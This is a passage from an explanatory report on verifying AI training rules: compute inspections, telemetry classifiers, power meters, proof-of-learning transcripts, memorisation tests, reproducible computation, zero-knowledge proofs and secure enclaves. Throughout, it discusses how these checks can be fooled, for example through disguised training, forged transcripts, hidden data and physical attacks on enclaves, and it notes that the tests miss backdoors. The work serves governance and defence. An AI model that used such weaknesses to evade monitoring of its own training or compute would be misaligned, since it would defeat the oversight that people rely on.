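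The limit that rule-makers choose makes an even bigger difference. *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), cites New York Times figures that put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ operations. About four inspectors could enforce a limit of that size across the whole 2026 stock of chips. A limit of 10²⁶ would need 38 inspectors, and the 10²⁴ cap proposed by Scher and colleagues would need about 3,800, not counting the people who approve smaller runs.

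Even the largest of these numbers is affordable, but they cover only the inspections and assume that all 50 million chips are on the register and run the snapshot firmware. Building the register and getting the firmware onto every chip would be much harder than staffing the inspections.

### Telling training from other work

The chips that train AI models also run climate simulations and run finished models for users. Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing unrelated work that regulators had no reason to examine. Until someone found one, owners would have to exempt some of their chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

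Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a possible solution in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second during about 1,400 runs of 162 jobs, on nine models of chip. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to recognise training from the readings alone. The classifier doesn't need the weights, data or code, so developers can keep them secret.

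The method works partly because training a model on a text takes roughly three times as much energy as using the model on the same text, since training also involves correcting the weights. The classifier sorted 98.2% of the recordings correctly. It identified 98.9% of the training recordings and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

Those results include some deliberately disguised training. When Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on kinds of disguise it had not seen before, it caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, but only 43% to 87% in the hardest single-chip cases. The largest system they tested had eight chips, so the method has not yet been shown to work on a cluster of thousands.

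All of this assumes that the readings are genuine, but an owner who controls a chip's software could report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore require hardware that protects the readings, signs them on the way to the verifier and prevents anyone from replacing the classifier.

### What a power meter can rule out

A meter on the power cable does not depend on the chip's own readings. Every operation uses energy, so it seems that a verifier could use the total electricity to calculate the most computing that could have taken place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* examines how tight that limit would be by calculating β, the largest amount of hidden computing that the meter cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machine's capacity. If β is 0.5, a machine could use half its capacity for undeclared work without an abnormal reading.

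The limit is loose because the energy used per operation varies. On Nvidia's A100 chip, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers involved. A reading twice the minimum could therefore come from honest work alone. The chip's idle power also varies.

Even with a perfect meter and a verifier who has confirmed the number format of the declared work, β could be as high as 1.16. It can exceed 1 because a chip performs more operations per second in some number formats than in others. An experiment concealed 0.41 machines' worth of work, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The meter alone is therefore a poor check on how much computing took place.

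Further information tightens the limit considerably:

- If the verifier repeats the declared work and measures its energy cost, β falls to 0.34.
- If the hidden work must also resemble the AI computations that the experimenters measured, instead of the cheapest possible arithmetic, β falls to 0.071.
- If the verifier also rules out the low idle power of a cold chip, β falls to 0.059.

Repeating the work helps only if the verifier knows the original run's clock speed, which no method deployable today can establish. Without that knowledge, β stays near 1. The analysis also assumes that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work took place. Its measurements come from a single chip model, and it does not extend them to a whole data centre, where many machines share power and cooling.

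Counting operations directly would avoid the energy problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the firmware. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant versions, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

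### Finding hidden sites

A verifier cannot use snapshots, telemetry or meters to check a chip it does not know exists. Large data centres give off a lot of heat, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes infrared imaging as one way to find undeclared ones. This assumes that the site is large enough to stand out and that analysts can tell it from other industrial buildings. Training the language model BLOOM used an average of about 150 kilowatts, no more than many commercial buildings use. Analysts also cannot distinguish AI training from weather forecasting by heat or electricity use alone. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks.

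Spreading training over many small sites weakens all of these checks, because each site has fewer chips to count and less heat to detect. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which describes recent papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, recommends countering this by tracking chips, running whistleblower programmes and limiting the hardware that people may own without registering it. The 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is one such limit.

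Cloud companies could also compare records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for each company to add up a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. The company would not need to see the customer's data or code. But a customer who rents from several companies may stay below the warning level at each, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that a run split this way will be difficult to detect unless the companies share information.

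### Asking the people who would know

A secret training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might disclose it. Baker and colleagues propose confidential channels through which employees could report violations to the verifier without making trade secrets public. Such programmes have many precedents and need no new technology. MIRI's summary also identifies whistleblower protection as an easy early step in enforcing restrictions on AI research.

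How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If 20 know, it is 18%. A company would struggle to keep a project involving thousands of chips within a small group. A government could choose its staff for loyalty and threaten their families, which would make the 1% figure far too high.

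Inspectors can also interview employees and compare their answers. This assumes that liars will contradict one another or give themselves away. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can look for the same violations without the prover's consent. But their findings are hard for anyone else to check, so a country that accuses a rival based on secret intelligence may not convince anyone.

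### The least guarded route

Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat picks the least guarded route, so a regime detects violations only about as often as its weakest check does. If inspections catch 90% of forbidden runs on registered chips but the verifier would discover only 30% of those on unregistered chips, the regime's real detection rate is 30%.

Doubling the inspections from 62 to 124 a month would raise the 90% chance of detection to 99% but leave the 30% chance unchanged. The money would be better spent on looking for missing chips. The route with a 30% chance of detection also weakens deterrence, because cheating that way is worthwhile if the gain from success is more than 43% of the loss from being caught. At a 90% chance of detection, the gain would have to be more than nine times the loss.

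The register is a likely weak point because even a small gap in it could leave out enough chips for a large training run. If it missed one chip in a thousand from a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, the 50,000 unregistered chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year at 40% of full speed. That is more than half of what it took to train GPT-6 Astra.

Several checks on the same route can make up for one another's weaknesses. If whistleblowers independently exposed half of the runs on unregistered chips, the detection rate on that route would rise from 30% to 65%. For this reason, Baker and colleagues recommend six layers of verification, each covering every route: security features in the chips, taps on the network, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. The layers help most when they fail for different reasons. A flaw in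 the firmware might disable both snapshots and telemetry, but an engineer could still call the verifier.

### Why an alarm is not a verdict

More checks also mean more false alarms. Suppose a verifier applies Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to 10,000 jobs that developers have declared as non-training, and ten of them are secretly training. Rahman and Tajdari measured their error rates on half-minute stretches of data, but this example assumes the same rates hold for whole jobs. The classifier would usually flag all ten secret runs, and occasionally only nine. It would also flag about 306 of the 9,990 honest jobs, or 3.06%. Only about 3% of the flagged jobs would be violations, even though the classifier is right 98% of the time.

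The sensible response is to look more closely at the 316 flagged jobs, which takes much less work than investigating all 10,000. Treating each alarm as proof would mean accusing about 300 honest customers. Ignoring the alarms would be just as unwise, because a flagged job is about 30 times as likely to be a violation as one chosen at random. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about half of the jobs flagged by both would be violations. After a third such check, 97% of the jobs flagged by all three would be. Running the same classifier again would not count as a second check, because it would probably repeat its mistakes.

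Nobody can yet do this calculation properly for power monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power-based detection mistakes other work for training, and argues that regulators need those error rates before they base decisions on the method.

Baker and colleagues suggest a graded response to ambiguous signals. The verifier would first ask the developer for an explanation and then conduct a focused investigation. If doubts remained, it could demand more intrusive checks on the equipment in question, then a temporary shutdown of the cluster, and finally partial penalties. An honest developer can usually settle the matter early by producing the records of the job.

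## Checking that the declared training run took place

Shavit proposes that developers supply a training transcript for each snapshot. The transcript contains the settings of the run, the training data in the exact order of use, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of all the model's weights saved during training. A verifier can use an honest transcript to determine nearly everything a rule might refer to, such as the compute, the data and the share of reinforcement learning. But a developer with something to hide could hand over the record of a harmless run instead.

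A verifier could repeat the whole run and compare the results. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, 2023) point out that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on compute as every AI developer combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a transcript by repeating only a small part of the run.

### Re-running a few segments

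Most of this work builds on a method that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check the work of untrusted computers that each do part of a training job.

At each training step, software works out the gradient for a batch of data (the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest) and moves the weights a little the other way:

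new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The result of each training step depends only on the old weights, the batch and the settings. Anyone with a checkpoint can therefore resume the run from that point without repeating the earlier steps.

The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which items of data went into each batch. If the data are private, it also publishes hashes of them, so that it cannot invent data later to fit the checkpoints. To check a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint Wₜ, performs the same k steps on the same data, and arrives at its own version of the next checkpoint, W′ₜ₊ₖ. It accepts the segment if

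d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance.

The tolerance is necessary because two honest runs of the same steps give slightly different weights. Jia and colleagues measured this error on two image classifiers, each trained for 78,000 steps. They expressed it as a fraction of the distance between two models trained separately from different starting weights. For the smaller classifier, repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the entire run with the same starting weights and data order gave an error of 0.96, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as a separately trained model would have. Segments therefore have to be short. Saving a checkpoint after every full pass through the data, which took 390 steps, kept the error well below 1, and many developers save checkpoints that often anyway.

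The verifier must also check where the run began, because a developer could take somebody else's finished model, train it for a few more steps and claim to have started from random weights that happened to be good. Jia and colleagues use a statistical test of whether the initial weights look random. The test rejected the smaller classifier's weights after seven training steps on average and the larger one's after a single step, when both classifiers were barely better than guessing. A developer that starts from an existing model must also supply a proof for that model, and so on back to a random start.

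To save computing, their algorithm re-runs only the segments in which the weights moved most, on the theory that a forger's errors are easiest to see there. They also describe picking segments at random, and for random picks the chance of success follows the same arithmetic as for chip inspections. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments of equal length and the developer has forged a fraction f of them. If the verifier re-runs s segments, and re-running a forged segment always exposes it, the chance of finding at least one is about

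1 − (1 − f)ˢ

If the developer has forged 50 of the 1,000 segments (f = 0.05), the verifier has a 64% chance of finding a forgery with 20 random checks and a 95% chance with 59. If the developer has forged only one segment, 59 checks have a 6% chance of finding it, and the verifier would have to re-run 950 segments to reach 95%. Random checks are therefore much more likely to expose a transcript that is false throughout than one that is false only for a short stretch.

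Re-running segments also takes a lot of compute for large models. Re-running 59 segments out of 1,000 takes 5.9% of the original compute. For Llama 3 405B, that is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four days on a cluster of 16,000 H100 chips. This is more than twice the compute of the largest training run that Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow.

Each check also reveals some of the training data to the verifier. If the verifier re-runs 5% of the steps in a run that passes over its data once, it needs to see 5% of the data. In a run with 200 passes, each in a new random order, checking 5% of every pass would reveal almost all of the dataset.

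### When the forger knows the true transcript

Jia and colleagues were worried about a thief who has the finished weights but no record of how the owner produced them. Their method succeeds if forging a record takes the thief at least as much work as training the model. They don't count someone who does all the work of retraining as a cheat, because that person gains nothing from the theft.

A regulated developer is in a much stronger position because it carried out the real run and can alter the true transcript instead of inventing one. It may also be willing to pay more than the cost of training. A company that has spent $100 million on a forbidden model might pay another $100 million for a convincing false transcript, and a government might pay several times that.

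Shavit therefore defined a harder problem, which he called Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A protocol for it is a pair (R, V), where R is the procedure that the developer must follow when training and reporting, and V is the verifier's test. The run produces weights Wₜ, and its true transcript is

T = {M, D, W}

where M is the settings, including the random seed, D is the ordered data and W is the set of checkpoints. The verifier should almost always accept a true transcript:

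Pr[V(T, Wₜ) = accept] > 1 − δ₁

where δ₁ is small. A forged transcript T′ = {M′, D′, W′} is one whose data or settings differ substantially from the true ones. In symbols, d₁(D, D′) ≥ δ₃ or d₂(M, M′) ≥ δ₄, where d₁ counts the data items added or removed and d₂ measures the difference in settings. The protocol is "J-efficient" if V takes no more than time J. It is "F-hard" if no forging algorithm A that runs in less than time F can achieve

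Pr[V(A(T), Wₜ) = accept] > 1 − δ₂

The definition allows for a developer that knows exactly what it did by giving the forging algorithm the true transcript T as input. A good protocol has a small J, which makes checking easy, and a very large F, which makes forging impractical.

As written, the definition rules out only forgers who succeed more often than 1 − δ₂. If δ₂ were small, it might still allow a forger who succeeded 90% of the time, so δ₂ has to be close to 1 for the guarantee to mean much. Choi and colleagues avoid this problem in their own definition by requiring the verifier to *reject* forgeries with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where δ₂ is small.

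Shavit had no protocol that met his definition and left finding one to future work, but he suggested ways to make forgery harder. For example, the rules could require every run to start from weights generated by a known procedure from a short seed. This would stop a developer from getting under a compute threshold by reporting one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last ended.

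The developer could also be required to commit to its data and settings before training by having the chip's firmware log a hash of them. At that point the developer cannot know what the weights will be when the firmware takes a snapshot, so it cannot prepare a false history that leads to them. This works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data during training.

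Finally, the verifier can keep some of its tests secret, so that the developer has to submit its transcript without knowing how the verifier will examine it. Shavit notes that the IAEA also does not disclose all its methods of detecting nuclear activity. This secrecy would probably deter a developer that fears exposure, but it is awkward for a regulator that has to justify its findings in court.

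Honest developers would have to keep transcripts for every run on a chip that inspectors might sample, because without the transcript, a snapshot from a small experiment looks the same as one from a huge run. That would be a lot to store, since each checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes.

### Testing what the model has just read

Choi and colleagues took on part of Shavit's problem. Their version, Proof-of-Training-Data, asks a developer to prove which data produced a model, but not which other settings were used. They wanted tests that used little enough compute to run on every segment, so that a verifier would re-run only the suspicious ones. Later work had defeated the original Proof-of-Learning check, and Choi and colleagues explain that deep learning theory is not yet advanced enough to prove a replacement robust against every possible forger.

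Their main test uses a quirk of language models. A model predicts text it has recently trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training moves on. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, they define

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. If the transcript is true, memorisation of a segment's data should on average peak at the checkpoint immediately after that segment.

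They tested this on the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. The peaks appeared where expected. The effect also appeared in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the exact order of their training data, and was clearer in the larger models. It was weaker near the end of training, when the weights change less at each step. When the experimenters inserted checkpoints that had not come from training, the peaks were missing, even though the model's loss on unseen text looked normal. Sampling 1% of the data was enough to see this.

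The verifier can use the same idea to check whether a developer skipped some of the data it declared. For each declared text, the verifier calculates how much memorisation rose during the segment and compares this with the rises for unseen texts. By definition, 10% of unseen texts fall in the bottom tenth of those rises, but texts the model trained on should rarely fall there. If 2% of the declared texts do, at most about 20% of the segment can be missing, because a larger omission would have put more of them in the bottom tenth. In experiments that left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, this test consistently distinguished even the 5% omission from honest training. However, it gives only an upper limit, so the verifier still has to re-run the segment to confirm that anything is missing.

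Extra data are harder to find. The verifier cannot test for memorisation of a text it doesn't know about, and the memorisation test found nothing when Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to a single segment. They added either 50% more web text or 5% of computer code, which would be about 25 million tokens. But the weights changed noticeably more than usual in that segment, and re-running it produced clearly different weights. The verifier can therefore use unusual weight changes to decide which segments to re-run.

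The remaining defence fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into a seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

where H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a number the developer chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public procedure turns s into the initial weights and a shuffled order for the data. Changing one letter in one document changes the seed and reshuffles everything. A developer that wants to pass off one dataset as another therefore cannot choose a convenient order for it, and the false order will not match the pattern of memorisation in the checkpoints.

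The new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any segments the verifier decides to re-run. That is low enough for regular use, and checking every segment removes much of the weakness of random sampling.

The tests miss modest amounts of undeclared data confined to a few segments. Choi and colleagues say the tests cannot detect copyright violations or a hidden backdoor (a secret trigger that changes the model's behaviour). This is a serious limitation for rules on dangerous data. The 25 million tokens of code in the experiment would have been about 0.3% of GPT-2's training data, and dangerous material could be a far smaller share of a modern dataset. The protection against forged data orders also does not apply to reinforcement learning. The experiments used models with at most a billion weights, a few hundred times smaller than Llama 3 405B.

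Re-running also requires hardware like the developer's, which the verifier may be unable to buy. Choi and colleagues suggest letting the developer do most of the re-running. The verifier picks a suspicious segment of, say, 1,000 steps, and the developer repeats it on its own chips, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. The verifier picks one of the 100-step pieces, the developer divides it again, and eventually the verifier has to repeat only ten steps itself. They had not worked out this version in detail.

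### Making a run repeat exactly

All these checks would be stricter if the verifier could demand an exact match, but computers do not repeat a training run exactly, because they round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip splits each long sum among many small units and then combines their results, so a different split can give a different total.

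The differences are tiny, but if the verifier accepts any answer within a tolerance, a dishonest developer can use that leeway to smuggle out information or to run altered software that leaves capacity for undeclared work.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that very little of this variation is truly random during inference, which means using a finished model. Repeated runs on rented Nvidia chips with ordinary, unmodified software gave results identical to the last bit, as long as they used the same chip model, software versions, number format, division of work among chips, and batch size (the number of requests the chips handled at once). Two A100 cards in different companies' data centres gave identical results. The content of the other requests in a batch made no difference.

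The exception was software that uses "atomic" additions, in which units add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this in some models with weights compressed to integers. In one of them, Qwen 3 8B, repeated runs gave different results with one piece of low-level software but matching results with another.

The developer therefore has to record its set-up once and one extra number, the batch size, each time the model runs. A verifier with that record can require an exact match, even without using the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding in several generations of Nvidia hardware, and checked it on a complete pass through Qwen 3 4B, a language model with 36 layers. The rounding errors are also evidence of which chip and software the developer used, since a different chip or different software would usually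 produce different errors.

Training includes the same kind of calculation, so the variation has the same cause and recording the set-up should help there too. But training also works backwards through the network to find the gradient, updates the weights, and constantly adds up results from thousands of chips. Cankaya's experiments did not cover any of this. Errors also matter more in training, because each step starts from the result of the last one, so a single wrong bit can spread through the rest of the run.

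Early attempts to make training repeatable were discouraging. When Jia and colleagues switched on the repeatable mode in a standard software library, the error over a whole run fell from 0.96 to 0.57 for their smaller classifier and did not fall for the larger one. The mode also slowed training and made the model less accurate. But in June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, reported exact repeatability for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips, with a 1.6% to 8.2% loss of speed. Larger models often need tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers across chips. The existing repeatable settings for tensor parallelism reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64% to 89%, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing new software to avoid this loss.

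Even with perfect software, chips occasionally get a calculation wrong without reporting an error, about once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours. A run the size of Llama 3 405B takes roughly ten million chip-hours, so an honest developer's transcript would contain about 100 to 1,000 errors that nobody could reproduce. A verifier that treated every mismatch as cheating would eventually accuse every developer, including honest ones. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell these faults from deliberate changes made to look like them.

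If those problems were solved, the tolerance δ could fall to zero, and the developer could no longer hide a small change to the weights inside a segment that the verifier re-ran. The verifier would still have to choose which segments to re-run, and 59 checks would still usually miss a single forged segment.

### Proving the run without revealing it

Re-execution requires the developer to give the verifier its data and weights, or at least put them on a computer that both trust. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, since the developer would produce it on its own machines.

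These proofs start with commitments. A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes the contents of a large collection of data, so that the owner can later reveal one item and prove that it was there from the beginning. A common kind is the Merkle tree. Software hashes each item, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash, the root, is left. To prove that an item belongs to a collection of a billion, the owner supplies only about 30 other hashes.

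Committing to data takes fairly little computing power, but proving that a calculation on it was correct takes a lot. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the reasons. AI chips are fast because they work with short, rounded numbers, whereas the proofs need exact arithmetic, often on integers 256 bits long. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one step of fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the job fits on a single chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

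Proving a training run is therefore much slower than carrying it out. Xia and colleagues report that a system called VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. VeriLoRA proves a light form of fine-tuning that leaves most of the model unchanged. Proving 1,000 such steps would take one chip between a day and a half and three days, which some developers might accept. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also points out that training suits slow proofs better than everyday use does, because training happens rarely and nobody is waiting for an answer.

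Baker and colleagues estimated that proving the full pretraining of a frontier model would take roughly 500,000 times the original computation, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote as the prevailing figure. At that rate, proving a $100 million training run would cost about $50 trillion.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could bring the extra cost of training down to between 2% and 10%. It works as follows:

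1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to a full description of one training step, to the dataset and to the initial weights. The description itself stays secret.
2. The verifier picks random items from the dataset, and the developer proves that it carried out one complete training step on them. This shows that the committed description matches what the chips really do.
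3. During training, the chips compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step, and the developer publishes the roots in a chain. A recorder on the network cables separately hashes the messages between machines, so that the developer cannot make up records for a run that never took place.
4. The verifier chooses a step and some random entries in its calculations. The developer repeats the step and supplies the values, and a public program produces a proof that they match the earlier commitments and that the sampled arithmetic is correct.

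The design can also enforce a compute threshold. The developer commits to a maximum at the start, each step's proof adds that step's operations to a running total, and no valid proof exists once the total passes the maximum.

Most of the saving comes from checking samples of the arithmetic instead of all of it, so the 500,000-fold and 2–10% figures are for different guarantees. With 4,605 sampled entries, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the entries is about 10⁻²⁰, but it rises to 63% if the error affects only one entry in 10,000. Anchuri and colleagues make a similar trade-off for inference. They check a few random paths through the network, which cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

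The 2–10% overhead comes from changing the training run and doesn't include producing the proofs. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures, proving one complete step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,024 chips about seven hours. They expect the proofs to use less than 1% of the training budget in total, which is plausible only because the verifier would challenge a tiny fraction of the steps.

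These are projections from measurements in much smaller tests, and the estimate for computing the Merkle roots assumes faster software than the team has so far. They expect a working prototype for large models within about 36 months, or by the middle of 2029, and list thirteen problems to solve first. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward half of training for a complete language model, using the same rounded arithmetic as the chips. Nobody has done this yet. They aim to demonstrate it first on a model with a million weights, and say that failure would mean redesigning the protocol.

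The design also covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Several of the largest recent models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are of this type. The design also excludes reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would add these cases later, and argue that pretraining should come first because every later version of a model descends from it. This order is sensible, but a developer could escape a rule that relied on the first version of the design by building a mixture-of-experts model, which many companies already prefer.

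*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a "proof of training" for language models that needs far fewer computing resources than earlier systems. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test sequences, so it cannot tune the model to pass. The developer then proves what score the committed model gets on those sequences. The table compares the resources each system needs, using figures reported by Liang and colleagues and Xia and colleagues. The systems ran on different hardware and with different settings, so only large differences are informative.

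| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step of an image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One training step of an image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One step of light fine-tuning of a language model | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished language model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds |
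| zkLLMPoT | A finished language model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

Committing to the weights took another 138 to 206 seconds for the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, but the developer has to do that only once. The auditor could check each proof in less than half a second. Liang and colleagues calculated the proving times by adding up benchmarks of the separate operations on one A100 chip, so a complete system might be slower.

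zkLLMPoT takes little computation because it does not prove anything about the training run. A developer that had used ten times the permitted compute, or trained on forbidden data, could get the same certificate as an honest one. Liang and colleagues say they set out to certify the result of training without proving the steps that led to it. Their method could be useful for showing that a secret model passed a test, but it cannot be used to enforce a compute threshold.

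### What a perfect proof would establish

Suppose researchers solve all these problems, and every step of a declared run comes with a flawless proof. The proof would establish that the final weights came from running a specific computation on specific initial weights, with specific settings and specific data in a specific order. A verifier could then count the operations exactly and search the dataset automatically for anything the rules forbid, so it could determine whether that run complied with most rules about compute, data or training methods.

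The proof would not show where the data came from, so a student model's proof would not include the compute used to train its teacher. It also would not show that the developer had no other runs, that the developer's customers use the weights in the proof, or that the model is safe.

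## Finding equipment that both sides can trust

The verifier needs a computer to re-run part of a training job, but each side has good reason to distrust the other's machines. The developer could rig its own to report whatever results it wants, and the verifier could bring machines that secretly copy the developer's weights and data. Copying is a serious worry because weights that took months of computing to produce can fit on a portable drive. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes. Every meter or recorder that a verifier wants to install in a data centre raises the same suspicions.

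The main proposals put the checking equipment inside the AI chips, in a separate small cluster that both sides guard, or on the network cables that connect a data centre to the outside world.

| Arrangement | Who makes it | Who controls it | What the developer takes on faith | What the verifier takes on faith | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chip companies | Whoever holds the machine, often the developer or its cloud company | The chip company, and the program both sides approved | The chip company, and that nobody has physically attacked the machine | On sale and in use; weak against an owner determined to cheat |
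| Jointly guarded cluster | The verifier supplies the computers | The verifier runs them; the developer guards the room | That its guards will stop every leak | That the developer's guards have not tampered with the computers | Proposal |
| Gateway on the network cables | Each side makes some of the parts | Each side controls its own parts | That it can see everything the verifier receives | That the data centre has no other way out | Detailed design; the parts exist, the device does not |

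*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative, and found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most were the least mature.

### What a chip can prove about itself

Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them run only firmware that carries an approved signature. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI chips could use secure boot to issue a signed certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model. Without secure boot, a developer could replace the firmware and run a job with the certificates turned off.

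Confidential computing goes further by keeping data encrypted in the machine's memory while a program works on it. The protected area is called an enclave. A remote user can check what is running there before sending it anything, a process called attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so that anyone can recognise the chip's signature.
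2. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it.
3. The user sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes. The number shows that the report is new.
4. The user compares the hashes with those of software that the user, or someone the user trusts, has read and compiled from source code.
5. If everything matches, the user sends the data through an encrypted channel that only that enclave can read.

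Nvidia's data-centre chips extend the protected area beyond the main processor. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), they also encrypt the links between the processor and the AI chips, and those between AI chips.

Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company could defeat this protection only by colluding with the chip manufacturer. That holds if the manufacturer has made no mistakes. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, explains that users must trust AMD to have built no backdoors, kept its master keys safe and written firmware without exploitable flaws. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024, according to an Intel count cited by Baker and colleagues. A manufacturer can fix some flaws with new firmware but usually cannot fix flaws in the silicon. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000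 each would cost $120 billion.

The programs inside the enclave can also have flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system WhatsApp uses to process private messages with AI and found 28 problems. Eight were serious enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy guarantees (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

The worst weakness for a verifier is that someone with physical access to the machine can insert a device between the processor and its memory and learn things the encryption should hide. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) puts the cost of recent attacks at under $1,000. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement about one of them, Intel repeats that its technology does not cover physical attacks of this type. Attestation also does not reveal where a machine is, so a valid report could come from a chip on an attacker's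 workbench. *Proof of Cloud* proposes requiring a second signature to show that the machine is in a known cloud company's data centre.

This second signature helps a customer who trusts the cloud company. But in AI regulation, the party under inspection often owns the data centre, so a verifier most needs to rule out the attack that manufacturers exclude. Between rival states, trusting the manufacturer is also a problem, since a Chinese verifier would have to trust Nvidia, an American company. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which concluded that no single technique could assure a buyer that a highly capable adversary had not altered a chip during design or manufacture.

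### Secret questions for a secret model

Confidential computing is more promising when the two sides distrust each other only moderately, such as when an outside auditor tests a company's model. The developer wants to hide the model's weights, and the auditor wants to hide its questions because a developer that has seen them can train the model on them.

In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried this. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes what each party could see. The institute and Anthropic each kept their real material on their own servers and published a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test program using the mock versions. Both organisations then read and approved all the code and checked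 the enclave's attestation, and they could consult a log of every action. The enclave, in Microsoft's cloud, received the real model and questions over encrypted connections, sent the results only to the researcher and then shut down. The researcher never saw the weights but could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so the participants spent most of the time reaching agreement.

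However, the model treated as secret was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test treated as secret was five rows of a public biology dataset. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation and carry it out, but not that either would trust the system with something valuable. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed this central goal.

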